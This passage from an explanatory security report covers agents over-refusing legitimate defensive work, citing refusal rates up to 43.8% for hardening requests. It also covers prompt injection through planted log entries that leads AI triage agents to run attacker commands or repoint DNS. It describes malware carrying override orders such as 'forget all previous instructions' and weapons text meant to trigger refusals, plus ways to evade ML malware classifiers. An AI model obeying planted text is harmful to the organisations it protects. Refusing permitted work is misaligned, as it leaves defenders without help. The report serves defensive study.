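Shah also points out that Sonnet 4.6 detected the attack in 115 of 160 trials and still ran dangerous commands in 31. However, all 31 could have been among the 45 trials in which Sonnet missed the attack. Similarly, Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands in 25 trials, which could all have been among the 32 in which it missed the attack. The Gemini case shows that a model can detect an attack and still take a harmful action, but these totals don't show how often that happens.

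The harmless records help separate the attack's effect from a model's ordinary behavior. Some described past incidents and the commands that had already fixed them, to test whether a model would run those commands again. With no attacker involved, Llama 3.3 ran dangerous commands in 44% of these trials and Opus 4.6 in 18%, slightly more than Opus's 15.6% influence rate under attack. Opus's influence rate is therefore weak evidence that planted text affected it, but the model also ran 14 planted commands word for word, which only the text can explain.

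Sonnet 4.6 ran no dangerous commands in 50 trials on harmless records, compared with 31 in 160 under attack. That difference is too large to be chance, so the planted text probably affected Sonnet's behaviour even though Sonnet never copied a command from it. It is less clear how much harm the commands would have done. Shah identified dangerous commands by matching patterns in their text, such as attempts to read credentials, without checking how accurate the patterns were. A cautious investigator might have good reason to run some of the flagged commands.

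Guardrails caught few of the 32 planted texts. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield flagged only the one with the most blatant wording, and Google's Model Armor flagged none. ProtectAI's open-source classifier caught one and wrongly flagged a harmless record. Amazon's guardrail did not inspect the results of tool calls. All of them detected the same texts when there was no log around them. Shah suggests that timestamps, service names and other log formatting make planted text look like normal operations, and that the filters were trained mainly on direct orders. Shah reported the problem to Google, which replied that its reward programme does not cover guardrail bypasses.

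### Planting a false repair

LogJack used the same attack texts for every target. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) instead describes an attack that tailors the text to the target system. It studies agents that diagnose and repair faults in company software. The attack exploits the agent's purpose, because an agent looking for the cause of a fault will readily accept a plausible cause that comes with a repair.

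The attack has four steps:

1. A program explores the target's public website and identifies the software behind it.
2. It sends many faulty requests containing the planted text, some of which the application records as errors. On one test application, 120 requests left 29 planted entries.
3. The errors raise an alert, which starts the agent. In the tests, this took more than 100 errors within a minute.
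4. The agent reads the logs, finds the false explanation and proposes or carries out the attacker's repair.

The attacker can therefore control when the agent runs and part of what it reads. The false repairs added an untrusted source of software, downgraded a program to a version with known flaws, or weakened a security setting. Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 trials with two agent designs, two models and three applications. The agent gave the attacker's repair in about 90% of them. The rate was 96% for GPT-4o and 84% for the newer GPT-4.1.

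By contrast, ten standard prompt injection texts never worked when the researchers tried them with the same delivery method on the combination that was easiest to attack. The agent identified the text as malicious in more than half of those runs and ignored it in most of the others.

The 90% includes repairs that an agent only recommended, so it is not a rate of completed break-ins. Human review may still be a weaker safeguard than it looks. When the planted text blamed an outdated web server, one agent looked up the server's exact version and added it to the diagnosis. An engineer asked to approve the repair would have seen the outsider's false explanation alongside a correct internal detail that no outsider should know.

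### Ghostjacking

In August 2026, researchers from the security company Tenet demonstrated similar attacks, which they named Ghostjacking, on agents connected to three widely used commercial services. The technique built on an earlier attack, Agentjacking. In that attack, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, a fake bug report led coding agents to run an attacker's code even when they had been instructed to ignore it.

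The demonstration with Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic for its customers, most closely resembles the Marlbeck case. The attacker sends a request that Cloudflare's firewall blocks but records. As SC Media reports, the request's browser description imitates output from a security scanner and describes a problem with the company's DNS settings, which direct web and email traffic to the right servers. When an analyst later asks an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent reads the attacker's text in the firewall's log. It then points the DNS settings at the attacker's domain and reports the problem as resolved.

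This requires an agent that can read the firewall's records and also change DNS settings. In the demonstration, the coding agent Cursor could do both through MCP connections. An agent that could only read the records could have written a misleading report but could not have moved the domain.

The researchers sent false errors to Datadog, which collects logs and performance data, and Sentry, which collects software errors, using keys that companies leave visible on their websites. These keys let a web page report its own errors, so anyone who copies a key can submit false errors. The researchers' errors recommended a repair that ran the attacker's code. Tenet found more than 2,700 exposed Datadog keys and nearly 2,400 for Sentry. Besides an exposed key, the attack needs an agent that reads the errors and can run commands.

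Estimates of how many companies are at risk vary widely. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) opens by claiming that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. It also reports that 42% of them (about 210 companies) use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog, which is probably where "half" comes from. A company that uses Cloudflare is exposed to this attack only if it also connects an agent with the right permissions. Tenet found at least 48 organizations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare setup, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies. The true number of vulnerable companies could be higher than 48, because Tenet may not have found every such setup, or lower, because an attack on a "potentially susceptible" setup might not succeed.

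Tenet also has a commercial interest in the result. SiliconANGLE's *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the company launched in June with a product that simulates an agent's likely next actions and blocks risky ones. Two months later, its researchers concluded that prompts and sandboxes (restricted environments for running code) are not enough and that companies need control over agents as they act. The independent work by Shah and by Pasquini and colleagues makes the basic mechanism credible, but the demonstrations were run under controlled conditions and do not show that criminals have used the technique.

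### Zero per cent and ninety per cent

Tenet reports that the Cloudflare attack worked in nine of ten runs against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6. The same model ran none of the planted commands in Shah's 160 trials, but both results can be correct.

Part of the gap comes from what each test counted. LogJack counts a hijack only when the agent copies the planted command word for word. Tenet counted a run as successful if the attack took over the domain, and the attack text described a problem for the agent to resolve. An agent that worked out the DNS changes for itself would have raised LogJack's influence rate but not its hijack rate. Sonnet's influence rate of 19.4% is therefore the fairer comparison, although it is still far below 90%.

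The choice of attack text probably explains much of the rest. Shah wrote 32 texts in advance and counted every failure. Conference demonstrations normally repeat an attack already known to work. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports that Tenet also had one AI session develop an attack against another. Each refusal revealed wording the target would accept, and the attacking session revised the text until it worked. The article does not say whether the Cloudflare text came from this process. If it did, the nine successes measure how reliably a finished attack works and leave out the attempts needed to produce it.

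Other studies also found that adapted text works much better than fixed text. Canale's fixed instructions, which included a fake tool call and a request to turn off alerting, never caused Gemini 4 to dismiss an attack, and Canale describes such strings as a weak test. When Pasquini and colleagues changed only the text of an attack that had never worked, it usually succeeded. But many of Shah's texts were also plausible repair notes, and Sonnet resisted them, so a plausible tone alone can't explain Tenet's result. The text may also have to fit the particular system and task.

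The agents also differed, since Claude Code comes with its own instructions and tools, while Shah used a simple test program with five tools. A model may also treat correcting a DNS setting as more routine than granting an account extra privileges or running downloaded code, which were actions requested in some of Shah's texts.

Nine successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 55%. Shah's zero successes in 160 attempts put the true rate below about 2.3%, but only for those 32 texts and that test program. Running Tenet's text through Shah's program, and Shah's texts through Claude Code, would show whether the wording or the agent made the larger difference. Until someone runs those tests, a security team should not assume that Sonnet's 0% will hold against an attacker who can practise.

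### One agent's finding as another agent's evidence

Tenet's Sentry demonstration involved two agents, Cursor and Sentry's own Seer, which analyses software errors. When a developer asks Cursor to fix an error, Cursor can request Seer's analysis through MCP. In the demonstration, Seer read the attacker's false error and presented the attacker's repair as its own finding. Cursor accepted the finding and ran the attacker's code, SC Media reports.

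The planted text looked less suspicious in Seer's analysis than in the original error report, where it was an odd passage in a field that outsiders can write to. In the analysis, it appeared as a recommendation from a trusted service, with nothing to show that a stranger had written it. A filter that looks for instructions in raw logs would find nothing unusual at that point, and a rule that tells Cursor to distrust outside data might not cover conclusions from another agent the company uses.

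The second agent may also have permissions that the first lacks. Yildirim and Kultekin, in a poster in AI Village's *Poster Archive* (2026), ask whether an attacker's text can pass between agents that share systems such as Slack, GitHub and Jira, and trigger actions with the second agent's permissions. If so, a company judging the risk of an agent that only reads and writes messages has to consider both that agent's tools and which other agents read those messages.

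Suppose Marlbeck splits its triage agent in two for safety. One agent reads the logs and writes summaries but has no response tool. The other can block addresses and disable accounts but sees only the summaries. An intruder can no longer address the second agent directly, but Pandey and Bhujang's tests suggest that summaries are the easiest output to corrupt. If the second agent acts on whatever the summary recommends, the intruder can still influence the firewall by corrupting the summary. Letting the second agent check the original log entries would help it detect a false summary, but would also expose it to the planted text.

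## Can malware talk an AI analyst out of examining it?

Security teams now give malicious files to language models to find out what the files do. An attacker controls everything in such a file, whereas an intruder who plants text in Marlbeck's logs can use only the few fields that a visitor's software fills in. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) uses the term "AI-analysis evasion" for the techniques that malware authors are developing to obstruct this analysis.

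### How a language model reads a file

Some malware is a script, plain text that a program called an interpreter runs line by line. A scanner can put this text directly into a model's context. Scripts often contain comments, which are programmers' notes to each other. The interpreter skips these notes but the model reads them, so a comment that does nothing when the script runs can still affect the model's verdict.

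Compiled programs, or binaries, consist of machine instructions and are usually too large for the model's context window, so other software first extracts evidence from them. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) explain in *ALIBI* that practical systems pass on selected items, including the file's readable text, its version details and the operating-system functions it calls. A decompiler can also turn the machine instructions into approximate source code. In some setups, the model is an agent that requests this evidence through MCP. Check Point Research (2025) warns in *In the Wild* that a few of these agents can also run shell commands.

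Extraction tools report text whether or not the program uses it. If an attacker adds a sentence to a binary, the tool will correctly report it. The error occurs when the model treats that sentence as an instruction or as a fact about the program.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Binaries Talk Back*, measured both errors with small, purpose-built programs. Each program had a clean version and an altered version that behaved the same way. When two models were tested on 20 programs, they proposed the unsafe action planted in the altered version in 35 of 40 cases and never proposed it for the clean version. Presenting the extracted text to the models strictly as data reduced the number of unsafe proposals to 15.

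A model may also count one planted string as three independent findings if three analysis tools each report it. Santos-Grueiro combined the output of three such tools. A rule that counted each tool's record separately accepted a false claim about the program in all 32 reports. When the rule grouped records that came from the same place in the file, it accepted the false claim in none of them.

### An order to report nothing

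In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a Windows program to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines. The program's author had named it Skynet and included a string telling any AI model that read it to forget all previous instructions, act as a calculator and reply "NO MALWARE DETECTED". The program also used a much older way to avoid analysis, looking for signs that it was running in a virtual machine. It seemed unfinished because it printed the data it collected to the screen instead of sending it anywhere.

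Check Point Research gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Both ignored the order and continued the analysis. This was a small test of two models in one setup, but later work found similar results. Choi and colleagues put direct orders into 35 malicious files that Gemini 2.5 Pro had identified correctly, and none of the verdicts changed to benign. This matches Pandey and Bhujang's result for log labels.

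### False signs of a broken session

A year later, SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) described a program for Macs that steals passwords and browser data and lets its operator run commands remotely. SentinelLABS links it with high confidence to an attack group aligned with North Korea. The binary contains 38 false system messages, about 3.5 kilobytes of text, about expired login tokens, exhausted memory or disk space, and repeated operation failures. The formatting around the messages imitates the markers an analysis tool might use to separate a sample's contents from the tool's own instructions.

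A model that believed these messages might conclude that its session had broken, then stop early or hand in an incomplete report, without being asked to declare the malware clean. The security team could mistake this for an ordinary technical fault. But the software around the model can easily check whether a token has really expired or memory has run out, without relying on what the model has read.

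SentinelLABS inferred the purpose of the false messages from their text and does not report testing them on any AI tool. On June 23, a month after someone uploaded the file to VirusTotal, the conventional engines there still did not flag it. That is weak evidence of whether the false messages work, because those engines mostly look for known patterns and do not read messages as a language model would.

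### Text that provokes a refusal

Providers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help with weapons. Many also run separate classifiers that can block a conversation. An attacker can try to trigger these safeguards with a file's contents, so that the model stops before it reaches the malicious code. The attack can succeed even if the model does not follow any instructions in the file.

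The best-known example is Hades, a family of malicious software packages that steals passwords and access keys from developers who install them. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* describes a long comment at the top of the main script, before the malicious code, with fake system instructions and text meant to trigger a model's safety rules. According to Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, the attackers use the comment to claim that the model is running without safety guidelines and then ask for biological and nuclear weapons.

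Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) gives a different account, quoting an analysis by the security company StepSecurity in which the text is an order to ignore the code below and report the package as clean. Both accounts could be correct, since the comment may contain both kinds of text and Zscaler lists two versions of the script. But the failures would differ, because a model that obeyed the order would wrongly report the package as clean, while one that refused would give no verdict.

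Some news coverage said that the trick had worked. In June, Report's *Hackers use nuclear weapon prompts to bypass AI safety systems* (2026) credited researchers with a test in which Claude halted its analysis, and cited Tom's Hardware as its source. But Tom's Hardware attributes the result to a user of the social network X, who gave the file to Anthropic's Fable model and received a "Chat paused" message. It calls the test "by no means scientific". Socket's report contains no test in which a model stopped, so the evidence for a halt is one person's attempt, reported second-hand.

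Socket says its own AI scanner caught one package from the campaign. That package did not include the script containing the weapons text, so the detection does not show that the scanner can withstand that text.

Tests of similar text have given mixed results. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) tried weapons text, legal threats and misleading comments on Claude Opus 4.6 as it untangled disguised code. In all seven tests, the model dismissed the text as unused code or prompt injection. But the blog post *Exploiting Thoughtcrime in LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude would not summarize a web page that the post's author had seeded with partial instructions for making chemical and nuclear weapons. The difference could come from the text, the model version or the filters around the model. Seven tests are also too few to rule out a refusal rate of perhaps up to 40%.

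The study of disguised code found that the malware itself triggered refusals more reliably. When a file contained readable functions that behaved like real malware, Opus 4.6 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 each refused in all three runs. When the same kind of code was heavily disguised, Opus analysed it fully. In some cases, the model labelled the whole file malware and then declined to read further. That would be enough for triage, but not for an analyst who needs to know what the malware stole.

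Other attackers have adopted the weapons text. In August 2026, Markovic's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* reported a fake request for a nuclear weapon inside a malicious script. The technique's name comes from ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026). BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) says the script was built to download a program used by UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia. It adds that no public report identifies an AI model or product that the text defeated. The text's spread is weak evidence that it works, because adding a comment to a script takes an attacker almost no effort.

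### A plausible identity

A cover story has been the most effective method in published tests, as it was in the logs. Choi and colleagues added text to malicious files claiming that each was part of a legitimate security product, which would explain its suspicious behaviour. They left the executable code unchanged but did not run the altered files to confirm that they still worked. The table shows how three models judged the files.

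| Model | Windows files rated benign | Windows files rated below malicious | Linux files rated benign | Linux files rated below malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 | 16 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 35 | 25 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

The claim to be a security product was a better fit for what the models could see in the Windows files, because security products also watch other programs and record what happens on a computer. The Linux files looked more like malware for taking over routers and other small devices.

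The middle column probably overstates the effect on GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude. Choi and colleagues chose the 35 Windows files because Gemini had rated the originals malicious, and the other two models may have been less certain about some of them from the start. GPT-5.5 Pro rated nine files suspicious both with and without the cover story. Even so, a lower rating can matter in a SOC that handles the most severe alerts first.

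Warning Gemini that the attacker controls a file's text, and that the text's claims need checking, reduced the benign verdicts from 29 of 35 to 15 of 35. Checking for the company's digital signature would be more dependable, because an attacker cannot produce one by typing the company's name into the file.

Skynet, macOS.Gaslight and Hades did not depend on a cover story of this kind. Attackers may not have tried it much yet. Researchers may also overlook it, since malware has long posed as legitimate software, while a comment about nuclear weapons obviously has some other purpose.

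### When the model gives no verdict

Socket calls the Hades comment "not a magical bypass", because conventional methods still detect the malware. Software can search for known patterns, measure the randomness of parts of the file, separate the code from its comments before analysing it, or watch what the program does. None of these methods involves a model that might refuse. A long passage about weapons in a package for biologists is also easy to search for.

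Conventional methods have limits too. After Choi and colleagues added their text, Windows Defender missed 10 of the 39 Windows files it had previously detected, apparently because the text changed the measurable features Defender relies on. Hades can reportedly erase itself when it detects a sandbox, which makes its behaviour harder to observe.

Suppose Marlbeck's file scanner sends each file to a model and blocks it only if the answer contains the word "malicious". A refusal doesn't contain that word, so the file gets through. Zscaler advises treating a missing verdict as a warning and escalating any file the model refuses to analyse. Marlbeck would need a third category for refusals, errors and unfinished reports, and would send those files to another tool or a person. The weapons text would then lead to closer inspection of the file. This approach would not catch malware whose cover story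 leads the model to give a confident clean verdict.

The rule adds little work if refusals are rare. If the model also refuses a large share of ordinary security work, analysts get another queue of alerts, which an attacker could lengthen by sending many files designed to trigger refusals.

### Refusals of legitimate work

Attackers and defenders use much the same vocabulary, so safeguards aimed at attackers can also block defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests made by defenders in a competition where student teams protect computer networks against professional attackers. It found refusals in 12.2% of the conversations, using a broad definition that included vague answers without usable detail.

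Models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems more secure and 34.3% of those about malware analysis, but none about analysing logs. Refusals may therefore be rare in a triage agent that reads only alerts but common in a tool that examines suspicious files.

Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. Saying that the work was authorized did not help. Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorization and 11.6% of those that did not. Part of this gap could arise because people mention authorization when they ask for something sensitive. When Campbell and colleagues removed the authorization statements and tried again, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But if they repeated only the refused requests, some of that fall could be chance, since a model may answer on a second attempt anyway.

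The highest rate, 50%, was for requests that had both the sensitive words and a claim of authorization. That figure probably comes from few cases, since the overall rates imply that only about 120 requests contained the sensitive words and about 135 mentioned authorization.

The three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all date from 2024, and these rates may not apply to current ones. Refusals still occurred in 2026, though. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes its author asking Claude Code to explain how a piece of malware related to Hades stole access tokens. Claude Code blocked the request and linked to Anthropic's usage policy and a program for verified security users. This is one case, reconstructed partly from memory, but Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also said in October 2026 that safety classifiers might interrupt malware analysis, although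 the company's general models could triage security alerts.

A person who gets a refusal can rephrase the question or use another tool, but an agent working through a queue at night may have no alternative unless its developer provides one. Developers often begin an agent's instructions by saying that it does authorized security work. If the competition results still hold, that statement could make refusals more likely.

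### Permission to analyse malware

Anyone can type a claim of authorization into a prompt, so providers have started to verify users' identities and attach permissions to their accounts. Anthropic offers three levels of access. The lowest, Defense Access, covers incident response and malware analysis, and the company aims to decide on applications within two days. Applicants must verify their identity, describe their work and meet security requirements such as two-factor login. Approved users may still have some requests refused, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw their access.

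OpenAI runs a similar program. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says that vetted defenders get fewer refusals for tasks including malware analysis, while safeguards still block work such as deploying malware or stealing credentials. It describes the standard level of trusted access as suitable for malware analysis, but OpenAI's help page *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists malware analysis among the tasks that may need a more specialized model. A security team could therefore be unsure which level to request.

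These programs may not help much against the Hades comment. They relax safeguards on cybersecurity work, but the comment contains requests for biological and nuclear weapons, which other safeguards cover. The attacker's text could still get a verified malware analyst's session blocked.

Many companies also reach a model through a security vendor's product, and their own approval may not cover that use. Anthropic requires vendors to get separate approval for each service or product. It accepts applications for defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts. OpenAI's program does not allow approved users to build their access into products for others. If Marlbeck buys a malware assistant, the tool's usefulness may therefore depend on an agreement between the vendor and the model provider.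 A change to the provider's classifiers could also make the tool refuse files that it analysed the week before.

Marlbeck could avoid that dependence by running an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on its own computers. No provider could then change the safeguards without Marlbeck's knowledge. But a model that refuses less is not necessarily safer to use on hostile files. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest refusal rate in the competition data, at 6.6%, but it also ran the attacker's planted command most often in Shah's tests on cloud logs.

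## How are trained detectors fooled?

The classifier on Marlbeck's laptops works only with numbers, so an attacker can't fool it with a cover story or make it refuse to read a file. To get malware past it, the attacker has to change those numbers without breaking the malware.

### The cheapest change that works

Many research classifiers for Windows malware use a set of features called EMBER. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) lists these features, including the number of web addresses in the file's readable text. A model made of many small decision trees combines them into a score between 0 and 1. Raising the score threshold for flagging a file reduces false alarms but misses more malware. The original EMBER model caught about 93% of malware when the threshold was set to wrongly flag fewer than one in 1,000 harmless files, and about 98%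 when it was set to flag up to one in 100.

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a linear model, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features it finds. Suppose Marlbeck's classifier worked this way, with a threshold of 2.0. It examines a malicious file that can write into another program's memory (weight 1.4), contains a block of data that looks encrypted (1.1) and has no publisher's signature (0.8). The weights add up to 3.3, which is above the threshold, so the classifier flags the file.

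The attacker now adds a help text, a set of icons and a link to a printing function, which are all common in harmless software and each have a weight of −0.5. The first two lower the score from 3.3 to 2.3, which is still too high. The third lowers it to 1.8, and the classifier labels the file harmless. The malware doesn't have to use any of these additions, so it works as before.

In general, the attacker wants the cheapest change that brings the score below the threshold while the program still does its work:

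minimize *c*(*t*) over all *t* in *T*(*x*), subject to *s*(*φ*(*t*(*x*))) < *τ*

Here *x* is the original file, *t* is a change to it, and *T*(*x*) is the set of changes that leave the malware working. The function *φ* turns the changed file into features, *s* computes the score, and *τ* is the threshold. The function *c* measures the size of the change, which might be the number of additions or the growth in file size.

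Attackers mostly add things to a program rather than remove them, because the program must still work. Removing the memory-writing function would cut the score from 3.3 to 1.9, but the malware may depend on that function. The same requirement rules out some attacks that seem easy in theory, because an attacker can often calculate a list of numbers that would fool the model but not know how to build a working program that produces them.

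Marlbeck could make additions useless by having the classifier ignore harmless features. But some legitimate software, such as a remote-support tool, might have the same three suspicious features. The classifier would then flag that tool even if the rest of it looked ordinary.

Email classifiers often use words as features. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues, 2025) uses a common method that gives each word in an email the weight log(1 + *n*) × log(*N* / *m*). Here *n* is how often the word appears in the email, *N* is the number of emails in the collection, and *m* is the number that contain the word. A rare word that appears several times gets a high weight. If an attacker misspells "authorization" or joins it to the next word, its weight falls to zero, but a human reader still understands the message.

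Kulal and colleagues counter this by correcting spelling and splitting joined words before they compute the weights. Their system reached 94.26% accuracy on later emails that were not in its training data, but a filter that labeled every email in that set legitimate would have scored 83%. Correcting the text may also remove a useful clue, since poor spelling has long been a sign of phishing.

### What the attacker can see

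In a white-box attack, the attacker has a copy of the model and can read its weights to work out in advance that three additions are enough. An attacker who sees only scores can try one addition at a time and keep those that lower the score, which falls from 3.3 to 2.8, 2.3 and 1.8.

An attacker who sees only the verdict gets "malicious" for the original file and again after the first and second additions, then "harmless" after the third. The first two additions seem to have done nothing, so the attacker can't easily tell useful changes from useless ones. This is the most realistic case for an outsider, because a security product usually shows that it blocked a file but not how far the file's score exceeded the threshold.

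Attackers usually get around this by training a substitute detector on other files. They develop an attack against the substitute, with full knowledge of its scores, and hope that the real detector makes similar mistakes.

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, August 2026) combined both approaches in a test on Android malware. Its program learns a strategy by trial and error against a substitute detector. At each step it either adds a piece of code from a harmless app or submits the malware for a verdict. It loses a point for each addition and each detection, and earns a large reward when the detector calls the file harmless. It then applies the strategy to the real target, where it sees only verdicts and can request at most twenty per file.

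The researchers tested seven detector designs, each with three sets of features and two training periods, for a total of 42 detectors. They paired every substitute with every target, for 42² = 1,764 combinations. On average, 78.8% of the malware got through within the twenty attempts. When the substitute had the same design and features as the target, 96.6% got through, after an average of 3.6 verdicts. When design, features and training period all differed, 73.0% still got through.

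In the same study, a version that chose its actions at random instead of using the learned strategy succeeded 59.4% of the time, with the same stock of harmless code and the same twenty attempts. The detectors were therefore fragile even against an attacker with no particular skill at choosing changes.

Feedback from the target also improved the attack's success rate. When McFadden and colleagues prepared files against the substitute and sent them to the target without adjusting them, the rate was only 43.3%.

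These rates are for research detectors that examine an app's contents without running it. McFadden and colleagues calculated how each addition would change the features instead of building and running every modified app. They only added code to the malware, and they took that code from real apps, so the results are plausible, but some of the modified apps might not work.

### An old classifier and current products

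In May 2026, Košťál and Jureček released a large collection of Windows malware that they had modified with five automatic generators, one of them in two configurations. The generators add sections, rename parts of the file, insert text from harmless programs or compress the whole program. For each original, the researchers kept the version that scored lowest on a 2018 EMBER classifier, with some allowance for file size.

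That classifier had detected 18,750 files in one set, and 18,441 of them (98.35%) escaped detection after modification. In a second set, 23,239 of 25,204 (92.20%) escaped. But the classifier was already weak against this malware, having missed about 58% of the first set before any files were modified.

A newer classifier, EMBER2024, detected 97.6% of the same original files, and the generators had much less success against it. The researchers also submitted files to VirusTotal, which had about 70 antivirus engines at the time. Most of the ten products that an independent testing laboratory had rated highly resisted the modified files, but several of the other engines were highly vulnerable. Generators trained against the 2018 classifier did especially poorly against the leading products.

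The study probably overstates the danger in one respect, because the researchers did not check that the modified files still worked, and a broken program is no use to an attacker even if it escapes detection. But it may also understate the danger, because they mostly left the generators at their default settings. They cite an earlier study in which the makers of one generator, MalwareTotal, evaded two commercial products more than 92% of the time.

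VirusTotal results also need careful interpretation, because vendors may configure their engines differently there than in the products they sell. A product on a customer's laptop may be able to send a suspicious file to the vendor for further analysis, or watch what the program does after it starts. Either step could catch a file that passed an engine on VirusTotal.

Altering a file can also make it easier to detect. In the first set, the 2018 classifier labelled 3,001 files harmless in their original form but malicious after the generators altered them. Almost all came from a generator trained against a different model, so changes that lowered one model's score could raise another's.

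### Twenty extra imports

A Windows program contains a list of the operating-system functions it may call, known as its imports. Classifiers rely heavily on this list because a program that can encrypt files and open network connections looks different from a text editor. But a program can list a function without ever using it.

In *Learning to Look Benign*, Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026) tested how well an attacker could evade detection by adding only imports to malware. They collected 3,799 Windows files, made up of malware and five kinds of ordinary software, such as office tools and media players. For each malicious file, their program found the kind of ordinary software the file most resembled. A second model then chose the imports most likely to make the file look like that kind of software.

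The table shows the share of malware that the detector still caught, averaged over 20 repetitions. The researchers compared their method with adding the chosen software category's most common imports and with adding random imports.

| Imports added | Chosen for each file | Most common in the category | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 75.0% | 83.7% | 87.2% |
| 10 | 58.8% | 77.4% | 87.1% |
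| 20 | 30.0% | 69.0% | 87.2% |
| 30 | 15.8% | 61.3% | 86.6% |
| 50 | 5.4% | 49.5% | 85.3% |

Random imports did almost nothing, whereas random additions worked well in the Android test. The difference probably comes from the pool of possible additions. McFadden and colleagues supplied pieces of real, harmless apps and allowed twenty attempts. Dautartas and colleagues drew from all 2,713 imports in their data, including many that don't help distinguish harmless programs from malicious ones, and allowed one attempt.

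The attacker in the import test also knew which features the detector used and had similar training data. An attacker without that knowledge might need more additions.

To test the method on real products, the researchers added 50 imports to each of ten malicious files and submitted both versions to VirusTotal. The average number of engines that flagged a file fell from 48.7 to 22.3, out of about 71. At least 12 engines still flagged each modified file.

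The imports may not fully explain the fall in detection. To keep the programs working, the researchers also added two new sections to each file and redirected its original function calls, which could have disrupted engines that look for known patterns. Submitting the same files with 50 random imports would have separated the two effects, but the study reports no such test.

### Text from a game

A similar attack worked on a commercial product in 2019. Researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber studied an antivirus product from Cylance, then owned by BlackBerry, and found that its model strongly tended to rate files as safe if they contained text from a particular computer game. They appended some of this text to malware. According to their summary in the AI Incident Database, this fooled the product for all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and for close to 90%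 of a larger sample of 384.

CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates reports of software flaws, put the attack's success rate at about 85%, while Cylance's own tests found 50%. The center judged that an attacker would need little effort even at the lower rate, because anyone can append text to a file without rewriting the program. In *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, Loeb (2019) criticized Skylight for publishing before telling Cylance.

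Cylance's product combined several models, but that did not prevent the attack. In terms of the linear example, the game's text had a large negative weight, and an attacker could add it without breaking the malware.

### Several detectors in a row

Most antivirus products examine a file in more than one stage. They typically first compare it with signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware. A static model then scores the file's contents, and a dynamic model may score the program's behavior in a sandbox. To avoid detection, malware has to get past every stage that examines it.

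Vendors rarely publish how the stages of their malware detectors fit together, so Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues built their own detector, OBELISK, for *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (September 2026). OBELISK has 236 signatures, a static model that uses EMBER features, and a dynamic model that reads reports from an emulator, which imitates a Windows computer. The researchers attacked it with modified versions of 700 malicious files.

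An evaluation of OBELISK compared four attackers. The first knew nothing about the system, the second knew the signatures, the third had a copy of the static model, and the fourth had both. In OBELISK's most thorough configuration, signatures alone stopped about 75% of the attacks from those who didn't know the signatures, but only about 25% from those who did and could avoid the patterns.

A high evasion rate in the laboratory can overstate the danger to a complete product, which may have other defenses. Suppose an attacker's changes fool Marlbeck's static model 80% of the time, and secret signatures stop 75% of all modified files. If the two stages fail independently, 0.80 × 0.25 = 20% of the files get past both. If the attacker has learned the signatures and they stop just 25%, the rate rises to 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%. Microsoft and other vendors store signatures on the customer's computer,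 so a determined attacker may be able to extract them.

Tests on single models can also make a product look safer than it is, because its stages may share a weakness and an attacker needs only some files to get through all of them. Ponte and colleagues did not attack the dynamic model directly because they found no reliable public tool for it. They also did not let the attacker adjust files based on the whole system's verdicts. A better-equipped attacker could therefore do at least as well as theirs.

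Making the detector faster creates another weakness. In the thorough configuration, every file that the first two stages classify as harmless goes to the emulator, and the average file takes four seconds or more. Faster configurations accept the static model's result when its score is very low or very high, and send only the uncertain files to the emulator. Some of these were about ten times as fast, and the quickest to train still caught about 96% of ordinary malware with about 1% false alarms.

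That configuration did much worse under attack. A file skipped the emulator if the attacker's additions lowered its static score enough. The researchers had also trained the dynamic model on only the uncertain cases, 3,373 reports instead of 67,611, and that model stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it. A buyer who compared the configurations on ordinary malware would see little reason to pay for the slower one.

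Even unsuccessful attacks slowed the system down, because modified files were larger and more likely to reach the emulator. Ponte and colleagues plan to study whether an attacker could use this to overload a detector.

### What hardening costs

The main way to make a classifier itself more resistant is adversarial training. The developer attacks the model, adds the successful evasions to the training data with the label "malicious", trains the model again and repeats the process. In mathematical form, the developer looks for model settings *θ* that solve

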